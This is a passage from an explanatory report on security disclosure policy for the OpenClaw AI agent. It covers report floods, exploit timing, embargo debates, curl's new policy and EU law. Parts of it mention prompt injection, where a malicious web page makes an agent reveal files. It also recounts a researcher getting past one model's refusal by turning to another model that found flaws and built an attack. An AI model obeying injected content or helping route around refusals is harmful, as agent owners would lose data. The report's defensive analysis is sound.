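The number of reports had a clearer effect on staffing. Steinberger said in his talk that volunteers couldn't handle the work, that reports rarely came with useful fixes, and that rushed repairs could break the product. He credited engineers at companies, particularly NVIDIA, with reviewing reports and strengthening the code. Tencent later supplied full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, along with a direct line to its own security team for sharing flaws. Steinberger used to make every release himself but now shares the job with another employee of the OpenClaw Foundation. Each release has to pass scripted checks, and automated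 tests of the agent run on every proposed change.

Companies that help also influence priorities. Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, and other firms pressed for improvements in deployment, audit records, identity separation and secrets handling. Businesses need all of these, but most would help an individual owner less than a safer default would.

### What stayed the same

OpenClaw 2.0 left the sandbox off by default, as TechSpot noted. In September, commands on the owner's machine still needed no approval by default.

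Convenience is a more likely reason for the decision than a shortage of developers, since a sandbox can stop an agent from reaching files and programs its owner wants it to use. OpenClaw's announcement cites 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), about half of all those the project had ever merged. The team began by simplifying installation and rebuilding the browser app, and security appears in a long list of other improvements.

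OpenClaw's documentation describes a compromise, a mode called "non-main" that sandboxes every session except the owner's main one. Making it the default would have matched Steinberger's own advice to sandbox agents in group chats, with less inconvenience to someone working alone. It would not have contained everything, because the gateway always runs outside the sandbox, as do any tools that the owner exempts.

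The trust model makes it hard for community reports to change a default such as leaving the sandbox off. A reporter can show that an agent without a sandbox is dangerous, and the maintainers can correctly reply that the documentation describes this as intended. OpenClaw did change other defaults after outside findings. For example, it limited its file-editing tool after Endor Labs' report. But those findings exposed a check that the developers had left out of one tool, whereas turning on the sandbox would change how the whole agent works.

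The release did improve security in other ways. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw now keeps the passwords it requests out of the chat history and the model's prompts, and shows where a plugin comes from before the owner installs it. One-time approvals for an automated task also expire if the task starts to behave differently. This change addresses a problem similar to the outdated permissions in the Patch the Planet review.

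### Moderation and appeals on ClawHub

Automatic scanning of skills gave the maintainers another queue to sort. Steinberger writes that they closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month. Around 460 of these, or about two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. By comparison, the maintainers closed an average of roughly 200 invalid security reports a month between January and April.

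The appeals aren't enough to calculate the scanner's error rate, because Steinberger doesn't report how many skills it flagged in total, and some authors whose harmless skills were flagged may never have appealed. The appeals also don't show how many malicious skills the scanner missed, which matters more to users. A stricter scanner would catch more of those, but the maintainers would have to spend more time on appeals.

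The burden of wrong warnings is probably worth accepting. An author who gets one loses some downloads and has to wait, while a malicious skill can steal every password on a user's machine. But the same team also has to spend time on appeals.

### Ending rewards and taking breaks

Other projects tried to reduce the number of reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project's bug-bounty programme, which dated from 2019, would stop on 31 January. He described this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate. He told etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown".

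AI accounted for only some of the bad submissions curl received. GitHub's slides quote curl's figures from mid-2025, when about 20% of submissions were AI slop and about 5% were legitimate. Most of the remaining 75% were presumably honest mistakes or poor work by people.

OpenClaw paid no bounties and still closed 746 reports as invalid, which suggests that ending payments alone can't solve the problem of invalid reports. Its 41% acceptance rate was much higher than curl's, but the lack of a bounty may not be the reason. OpenClaw was new and full of undiscovered flaws, so even a careless search was more likely to find a real flaw there than in curl's older code.

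curl also found that the reporting system matters. When it ended the bounty it moved its reports from HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes, to GitHub. A month later it moved back, and *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the switch a mistake. Reporters still receive no money. Stenberg had predicted that the best ones would keep coming anyway, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. It is hard to test this, because AI reports were improving at the same time: Aniszczyk and colleagues saw a marked rise in quality a few months into 2026.

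The curl project took a break from security reports that summer, and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that the foundation watched for emergencies and none came. Reports fell only slightly below their usual number. September was a record month, with 34 published CVEs, all from before the pause. Three weeks without an emergency are weak evidence that a break is safe, because any real flaw reported in that time had to wait for attention. But without breaks, tired volunteers may make worse decisions or leave.

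Filippo Valsorda, who formerly led security for the programming language Go, questions whether maintainers owe reporters a response. He used to teach his team to give security reports special treatment, because the finder was doing the project a favour by keeping the flaw secret. He abandons that rule in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. The rise in duplicate reports supports his view, since one person's silence protects users very little when others are finding the same flaw. But users still need a fix, as OpenCode's unread mailbox showed, so a maintainer who ignores a report without checking it may leave them exposed.

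### Sending fewer reports, or asking first

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, ran a pilot in which they sorted AI findings before maintainers saw them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. The projects included AutoGPT, an early AI agent, and FastMCP, a library for building MCP tools.

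Microsoft's model searched the code first, and GitHub's security researchers removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out a repair for each. 商傳媒 reports that they spent about two days on each project. Across all the projects, that comes to between 12 and 84 person-days, depending on how many of the seven worked on each project at once.

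If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings became reports. At half an hour each, maintainers would need 1,000 hours to read 2,000 findings, but only about 50 to read the 99 reports.

By 15 November, the projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of those fixes. The other 44 remained unfixed, even though the reports had been checked and came with suggested repairs. A maintainer of Netty, a library for network software, said the bottleneck was now maintainers' limited time for repairs rather than finding flaws. The results also come from companies with a product to promote, since Microsoft announced a new version of its security model alongside them. They do not include the number of flaws that maintainers rejected, a figure Steinberger did provide for OpenClaw.

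Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner, by contrast, sends findings to projects without human review, but only if the project has agreed to receive them. Maintainers learn of real flaws sooner and, because they have agreed to this, can prepare for the extra work, but they have to do all the checking themselves. A project with paid staff and its own AI tools might prefer this, while ten checked reports would be more useful to a volunteer with an hour a week.

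Neither scheme removes the limit on how quickly flaws can be repaired. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by May had no known fix, and finding flaws faster would add to that backlog unless repairs also sped up.

### Credit for finding and credit for fixing

Steinberger blames much of the flood of reports on a security industry that rewards people for finding flaws but not for fixing them. He wants "I found and fixed a vulnerability in OpenClaw" to count for more than a frightening title on an advisory. Aniszczyk and colleagues ask people to send a proposed patch when possible, with tests that would catch the flaw if it returned.

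People had already abused the credit OpenClaw gave for contributions. Its maintainers used badges that showed how many of a person's pull requests the project had merged, and treated a high number as a sign of trust. Koc told GitHub that people copied other contributors' pull requests to raise their totals, so the maintainers had to work out which version was the original. Steinberger also described a company that used an automated pull request to advertise its product. Another maintainer, Josh Lehman, recalled contributors who each opened several hundred pull requests with automated systems.

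Rewarding fixes would therefore attract some of the same behaviour as rewarding reports. It could also be more dangerous, because a bad patch can add a new flaw, whereas a bad report wastes a maintainer's time. Someone who has gained the maintainers' trust with copied work may also get less scrutiny for the next change.

The maintainers have started looking for evidence that is harder to copy. Steinberger values screenshots of tests and transcripts of contributors' conversations with AI agents, because they show how the person arrived at the change. "Nobody cares if you wrote the code or not," he told GitHub, provided the person had thought about the feature. An agent could also produce a false transcript. Maintainers could give credit only for reports with a working reproduction and a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. That evidence would be harder to fake, and maintainers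 could run the test themselves.

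## Publishing or fixing quietly: the evidence on timing

Once maintainers have confirmed a flaw, they must decide when to make it public. Secrecy gives them time to prepare a fix before attackers know where to look, but it can also slow the fix down, and it doesn't protect users from attackers who have already found the flaw. Its value depends on whether it delays attackers for longer than it delays the fix.

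Older evidence for publishing came from companies that were slow to act. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang studied real patches and reported in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Valsorda also credits the full disclosure movement with showing companies that threatening to sue people who found vulnerabilities was counterproductive.

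Pressure from a disclosure deadline works on a company that could patch faster but has other priorities. It helps less when a project has too few people to do the work. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed four flaws within a day of Cyera's private report, while Ollama published no fix in response to Striga's 90-day deadline. The more recent evidence is mostly about attackers, who now act much sooner after a flaw becomes public.

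### How soon attacks followed

| Software | What became public | First recorded attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| cohttp | Proposed fix, August 2026 | Probes of one website | About 10 minutes |
| marimo | Advisory, 8 April 2026 | 9 April | 9 hours 41 minutes |
| Langflow | Advisory, 17 March 2026 | 18 March | About 20 hours |
| Flowise | Advisory, September 2025 | Reported in April 2026 | More than six months |

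None of these programs is a local agent. Cohttp is a web library for the OCaml programming language, marimo is a notebook for writing and running Python code, and people use Langflow and Flowise to build AI applications on a server. Attackers often reach such programs over the internet, so these cases are a better guide to an exposed OpenClaw gateway than to one that accepts only local connections.

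The cohttp flaw was a path traversal. Someone found it with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and the maintainers received the report privately through the trading firm Jane Street. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) writes that he posted the fix publicly so that more people could review it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving path traversal attempts. He concluded that automated programs were monitoring public code for security fixes.

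The timing may be a coincidence. Automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time, and Madhavapeddy gives no count of such requests from before he posted the fix. A comparison with the previous week's logs would have made the case much stronger.

His other experiment is better evidence that flaws are getting harder to keep secret. Before studying the patch closely, he asked AI models to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused for security reasons, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent built a working attack in under a minute. So a vague hint may be enough to lead an attacker to a flaw, even if one company's model refuses to help.

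Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their published descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. The sample is small and the model is now old, but the experiment shows how much a description can help an attacker who could not have found the flaw alone.

The marimo and Langflow attackers apparently worked from descriptions too. No public attack code existed for either flaw at the time, but each advisory named the faulty part of the program and explained what was wrong with it. The cloud-security company Sysdig recorded the attacks on decoy servers running the vulnerable software. In its *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), an attacker connected to a decoy, checked that the attack worked, and later stole the planted passwords in under three minutes. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes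 automated attempts on Langflow, followed by attackers who searched the machines for passwords and keys.

Anyone who waited for attack code to appear before updating would have been too late. In an older Unit 42 study of public exploits, half had appeared within a month after the patch, which gave users more warning. Official lists were no faster in the marimo case. The flaw had no CVE identifier at the time of the first attack, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* shows that the US government added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws two weeks later, on 23 April.

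Sysdig put up its decoys only after the advisories appeared, so it could not have seen any earlier attacks. It also recorded few attackers. One address exploited the marimo flaw in the first 12 hours, although another 125 probed the decoys. Six addresses attacked Langflow in 48 hours, and four of them probably belonged to one operator. The times show how quickly the fastest attackers acted, and most owners of these programs would have faced an attack later, if at all.

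Flowise's developers released a fix and an advisory in September 2025 for a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The following April, The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw from a single IP address. More than 12,000 Flowise installations were reachable from the internet, though some had presumably installed the fix. Keeping the flaw secret for another month in 2025 would not have protected owners who still hadn't updated by April.

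### What "minus seven days" measures

Madhavapeddy also cites *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security company Mandiant, which estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw is minus seven days, or a week before the patch (Kutscher, 2026). Because this is an average and doesn't predict when any particular flaw will be exploited, it may still matter when maintainers publish.

The figure is an average over flaws that attackers are known to have used. For each one, researchers compare the date of the first known attack with the date of the patch, and the result is negative if the attack came first. Suppose attackers used seven flaws 16 days before the patch and three flaws 14 days after it:

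(7 × −16 + 3 × 14) / 10 = −7.

The mean is minus seven days, although attackers exploited none of the ten flaws a week before its patch. The calculation also leaves out unexploited flaws, so it can't show how likely attackers are to exploit a newly reported one.

The result depends largely on the share of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a patch exists. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that Mandiant counted 138 exploited flaws for 2023, of which 97 (70%) were zero-days. According to Duo, the share was 62% in 2021 and 2022.

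That change alone could turn a positive mean negative. Suppose attackers use zero-days 30 days before the patch on average, and other flaws 60 days after it. If the share of zero-days rises from 62% to 70%, the mean falls from about plus four days to minus three, even though attackers are no faster at exploiting flaws after a patch.

Attackers also seem to have become faster. Duo reports that the mean fell from 44 days to 32 between 2020 and 2022, while the share of zero-days stayed almost the same. But means can mislead about the past too. The mean for 2018 and 2019 was 63 days, yet Mandiant found that most attacks in those years came before the patch or within a few days of it. A few flaws that attackers first used much later must have raised the average. Sysdig quotes a different project, Zero Day Clock, whose median for 2018 was 771 days, so the two projects clearly measure different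 things.

CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* explains that some of the attack dates in the 2023 data are estimates, because victims often don't publish when an attack began or give only the month or quarter. Unnoticed attacks would make the true figures earlier still.

The software in Mandiant's data also differs from a local agent. Kutscher gives the figure of minus seven days in a passage on network equipment such as routers. The three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Spies and extortion gangs have good reasons to look for secret flaws in those products. They may have similar reasons to study OpenClaw as more companies adopt it, but the figure doesn't measure that.

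A zero-day attack comes before the patch, so publishing the patch cannot have caused it. The figure of minus seven days is not evidence that publishing fixes leads to attacks. It does show that keeping a flaw secret sometimes fails to protect users, because attackers already know about it. The marimo and Langflow cases are more useful for understanding what happens after publication, though there are only two.

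### Why a quiet fix is only partly quiet

When an open-source project fixes a vulnerability without explaining the change, it still publishes the changed code. Attackers can learn about the vulnerability from that code, while users see only a routine release.

Linux developers have long accepted this risk. They often repair a flaw in the open without drawing attention to it, because they expect attackers to miss one change among so many. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes how this failed in the spring. Hyunwoo Kim found a serious flaw and told a closed list of Linux security engineers why it mattered, while the repair went into the public code without an explanation. The engineers planned to keep the security impact secret for a few days, but someone outside the group noticed the change, worked out what it fixed and published the finding.

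A conventional embargo might not have lasted either. Nine hours after Kim reported the flaw, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported it to the developers. An attacker who found it that day would not have reported it.

AI makes it easier to watch every change. The post's author gave the repair to three models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three identified it as one from the full entry in the project's history. Given only the changed lines, Gemini rated it as certain to be a security patch, ChatGPT as likely and Claude as unlikely. The author ran each test once and didn't try any ordinary changes for comparison. A model that labelled every change a security fix would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms an attacker would have to sort through.

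Attackers can tolerate many false alarms, though, if an agent can check each one in minutes. They also find more real fixes as projects repair more flaws. The post recommends very short embargoes, on the grounds that AI helps defenders write and test repairs faster too.

Some silence is hard to avoid, because maintainers usually need time between adding a fix to the public code and shipping a release. OpenClaw's maintainers kept that gap short for the flaws Cyera reported. Silence does harm when it continues after the release, as it did with Ollama's memory leak, because it mainly delays the people who need to install the update.

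### The case for dropping embargoes

Valsorda argues that private reports used to give maintainers knowledge of a flaw and time to fix it before attackers found out, both of which were scarce. He thinks neither is scarce now that anyone can use a language model to find many of the same bugs. He says maintainers should focus on sorting findings, repairing real flaws quickly and preventing new ones. He admits in a footnote that not everyone has the best models yet, but expects openly available ones to catch up within one to three months. Madhavapeddy's experience with DeepSeek suggests that these models have sometimes caught up already.

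He also points out that attackers have to sort real flaws from false ones, just as maintainers do. This gives maintainers some protection, but it is limited because an attacker can stop as soon as one finding works, while a maintainer has to examine every plausible report.

Other maintainers had reached similar conclusions by the spring. On a security mailing list in April, Jeremy Stanley wrote of being "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find anything found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. In the same discussion, Alan Coopersmith said the maintainers of the Linux kernel and three DNS servers (programs that look up internet addresses) seemed to agree.

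*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) called public reports careless because they put maintainers under time pressure and give attackers directions. The company wrote from its sales address and was promoting AI as a way to filter reports, so it stood to gain from the argument. But it also reported from its own experience that one of its most effective ways to find flaws with language models was to collect problems that engineers had described in public, which an attacker could also do.

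Jacob Bachmeyer replied that embargoes have drawbacks and may bring no benefit if someone else can run the same tool. An honest second finder will send the maintainers a duplicate report, but a dishonest one will begin attacks while the maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret. Bachmeyer therefore proposed treating duplicate reports as a sign that a flaw is already partly public, and ending the embargo so that it can be fixed faster.

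That rule is more practical than assuming every AI finding is common knowledge. It does depend on chance, because the second finder may be an attacker who never reports the flaw, so a maintainer with only one report knows very little about how many other people have found it. But a second report is much better evidence that others know about the flaw than the finder's choice of tool.

*Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) focuses more on how secrecy affects the people who write the fixes. Under an embargo, they can't put the repair in the public code, run their usual automated tests there or ask a volunteer to review it. They also have to remember who knows about which flaw, often while keeping several secret at once. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgets one step of a long procedure. He recommends that open-source projects handle flaws of low and medium severity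 in public, like ordinary bugs, but says his predictions about the results are speculation.

Bressers concedes that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months may help attackers, but he thinks the question of whether a policy helps developers is more neglected. Helping developers also matters to users, who get no fixes from a maintainer who has quit. But skipping an embargo saves maintainers time, while the owner of an agent may lose passwords. Bressers is right about maintainers' legal duties when he points out that open-source licences promise nothing, but this doesn't protect the agent's owner.

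Handling flaws in public would at least make delays visible. Bressers observed in May on his site, Open Source Security (2026), that companies find it easier to put off fixing a flaw with a low rating, and that researchers paid by a company will probably accept whatever rating it wants. If the flaw is in a public tracker, customers can see how long it has gone unfixed and question the rating.

### What curl changed

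curl adopted such a policy on 26 October 2026. The project now asks people to file flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, and keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and an accompanying post that the flood of reports had brought the main maintainers to the limit of what they could manage. In recent years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high.

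Stenberg hopes more people will share the work of handling each report by checking ratings, reviewing fixes and looking for the same mistake in nearby code, though he doesn't expect the total work to shrink. Outsiders were already doing some of this with AI, but only after curl announced its flaws, and by then an incomplete fix had shipped. In a public process, they can point out that a fix is incomplete before it is released. That could have helped OpenClaw, whose maintainers repaired its command filter several times without catching the related cases.

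He also admits that the policy gives attackers slightly longer to use each flaw against users. They get some of that time because anyone watching curl's GitHub page can see a flaw immediately, but the project sends the full record to the CVE database only when it ships a release with the fix, perhaps several weeks later. Companies that rely on automatic alerts don't learn about the flaw until then. The policy therefore favours people who watch the project closely, including the Linux distributors who package curl and any interested attackers.

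The first large test came within two weeks. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 suspected flaws on 5 November, one rated medium and the rest low. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers filed all of them publicly, over several days to ease the workload. They confirmed five as low-severity flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and in one the scanner had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

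These results support Stenberg's assumption that reporters almost never understate a problem. He was replying to critics who worried that someone would mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. In this batch, every misrated bug had been rated too severe. But the maintainers have also raised their standard for calling something a flaw, which would lower the number confirmed. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed and publicly visible when he wrote.

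The project still keeps its worst flaws secret until it releases a fix. On 15 September, before the new policy, it received a report of a bug that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run commands on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed the bug within hours, kept it private and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced about a week ahead that a serious fix was coming, but held back the details until the release on 14 October. The announcement gave users time to prepare. If Madhavapeddy is right about rumours, it also gave attackers a reason to start searching, though it named no part of the program.

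That flaw also complicates Valsorda's argument. Stenberg says curl received hundreds of reports within a few months, all made with some help from AI. Yet he credits this flaw to one person, Luna Tong at Anthropic, who used the company's own scanner. curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. Widely available tools may keep finding the same minor bugs while serious ones remain rare.

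curl's rule would be harder to apply in a local agent project, because the severity ratings are less dependable. OpenClaw's canvas flaw, for example, had two CVSS ratings, one above curl's threshold and one below it. curl avoids such conflicts by using its own four severity levels. Minor flaws in an agent can also become dangerous when an attacker combines them, as Cyera's attack showed, or when a prompt injection lets a stranger reach them. An agent project that copied curl's policy would need to rate each flaw by what a deceived model could do with it.

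The rule would also save less work for OpenClaw than for curl. About a third of the advisories in ClawAudit's benchmark were high or critical and would stay private, compared with fewer than a tenth of the submissions to curl.

### Red Hat's defence of coordination

Red Hat, which sells and supports Linux, still coordinates releases so that the fix and the details come out together on an agreed date. A leak ends the embargo at once because, Red Hat says, customers then need to know about the risk. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI "cannot trump" a process built on people and trust.

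Coordination is most useful when several organisations have to act before users are safe. If ten companies build a flawed component into their products, publishing the flaw as soon as the first company has a patch exposes the customers of the other nine. Local agents have this problem too, because other companies build products on OpenClaw and, as 360 found, may be slow to update their copies. An early private warning to these companies would help their customers more than it would help people who install OpenClaw directly.

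But every additional company that knows about a flaw could leak it, and waiting for the slowest company leaves everyone else unpatched. OpenClaw's maintainers also can't warn the owners of forks they don't know about. A short embargo with a fixed end would work better than one that lasts until every company is ready.

Red Hat's Vincent Danen instead takes the minus seven days as a reason to focus on defences other than the patch. If attackers exploit a flaw a week before anyone publishes it, he told CX Today, "that patch almost doesn't matter, it's everything else". Those other defences have to block the attack until a patch is available, and they give an organisation time to choose which patches to install first. For the owner of a local agent, they would include a sandbox, a gateway closed to the internet and few stored passwords. OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off by default, so many owners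 don't have that protection.

### Closing the code

MyClaw's *OpenSource Security Alarm* reports that Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, announced it would close its core code because AI scanners could search it so easily for flaws. Steinberger answered that OpenClaw faced the same threat. He responded by strengthening the code, publishing advisories and releasing fixes quickly, although the rapid changes kept breaking things for users. MyClaw sells OpenClaw hosting, so its summary is not neutral about which response is better.

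Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* gives Cal.com's reasoning some support. It predicts that attackers will target open-source software most, since flaws are easier to find when the source is available. But it also predicts that AI tools will soon find flaws by analysing a copy of the finished product. A company that runs its software only on its own servers can keep that copy away from attackers, but the developers of a local agent can't, because users install the program on their own machines.

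Hiding the source would probably achieve even less for OpenClaw. It is written in JavaScript and TypeScript, which developers often distribute in a form that a person or a model can still partly read. Attackers could still compare two versions to see what an update changed. People have also already made tens of thousands of forks, which would remain public. The project would lose much of the help it gets from outsiders who read the code, including people who send fixes with their reports.

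### What EU law requires

The law now limits how long companies can keep some flaws to themselves. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under its text, reporting duties have applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

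These deadlines start when a manufacturer learns of an attack. A private report of a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting doesn't trigger them, so the Act allows an embargo. The first notice goes to authorities through a restricted system, not to the public.

Open-source projects have lighter duties, and many have none. The Act doesn't cover people who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for, or free software supplied outside commercial activity. But a company that sells a product built on OpenClaw has to report attacks on that product, even if the faulty code came from OpenClaw.

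Open-source software stewards fall between these groups. They are organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use, and the OpenClaw Foundation may well be one. Stewards have to report exploited flaws only to the extent that they help develop the software, and authorities can't fine them under the Act. The article that gives stewards this duty takes effect with most of the Act on 11 December 2027, so on a plain reading the duty doesn't bind them yet.

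From that date, manufacturers must also publish information about the flaws they have fixed. In justified cases they may delay this, but only until users have had a chance to install the update.

### One flaw under each policy

Suppose 100,000 people run a local agent, and a researcher reports that a malicious web page can make it reveal a file outside its permitted folder. The maintainers rate the flaw as medium severity. They need 14 days to fix it in private, but only 7 in public, where volunteers can help with testing.

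When a release comes with a security warning, half of the users still on the old version update every 20 days, which is about the median time Sysdig quotes for organisations to install patches. If the release looks routine, it takes 60 days for half of them to update. The table counts installation-days, meaning one unpatched installation for one day on which attackers could know about the flaw.

| Policy | Attackers could know from | Fix released | Before release | After release | Total |
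|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo, then fix and advisory together (Red Hat) | Day 14 | Day 14 | 0 | 2.9 million | 2.9 million |
| The same, but an attacker already knows | Day 0 | Day 14 | 1.4 million | 2.9 million | 4.3 million |
| Public report, released when fixed (Bressers) | Day 0 | Day 7 | 0.7 million | 2.9 million | 3.6 million |
| Public report, scheduled release (curl) | Day 0 | Day 28 | 2.8 million | 2.9 million | 5.7 million |
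| Quiet fix that attackers notice immediately | Day 7 | Day 7 | 0 | 8.7 million | 8.7 million |
| Quiet fix that attackers notice after 60 days | Day 67 | Day 7 | 0 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million |
| Closed code, advisory without details (Cal.com) | Day 17 | Day 14 | 0 | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |

The curl row assumes releases every eight weeks, so a flaw waits four weeks on average for the next release. The closed-code row assumes attackers need three days to work out what the update changed.

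The embargo does better than a prompt public fix as long as attackers probably don't know about the flaw already. Let q be the chance that they know from the first day. Before the release, the embargo then costs 1.4 million × q installation-days on average, and the public report costs 0.7 million. Secrecy is worth it if

q < 7 / 14 = 50%.

More generally, an embargo is worthwhile only if q is lower than the time a public fix takes divided by the time a private one takes. Valsorda and Stanley in effect believe that q is close to 100% for anything a language model can find, which would favour the public report. For a flaw that took a person weeks of unusual work to find, q may be very low. The calculation also assumes that one attacker who knows the secret does as much harm as all the attackers who read a public report. If publicity brings many more attacks, an embargo can be worthwhile even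 when q is above 50%.

The quiet fix does badly because it slows updates. It beats the embargo only if attackers overlook the changed code for more than 95 days, which seems optimistic for a popular agent now that models can examine every change. Closing the code looks slightly better than any other option in the table, but the calculation starts with a report from an outsider, and a closed project would receive fewer such reports.

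The choice between an embargo and a prompt public fix matters less here than how quickly people update. Switching from the public report to the embargo saves at most 0.7 million installation-days. If half the remaining users updated every ten days instead of every 20, the total would fall by 1.4 million under either policy. If automatic updates reached half the remaining users every two days, only about 0.3 million installation-days would remain after the release, and the public report's extra 0.7 million would more than triple the total. Secrecy before a fix therefore matters most for projects whose users install fixes quickly.
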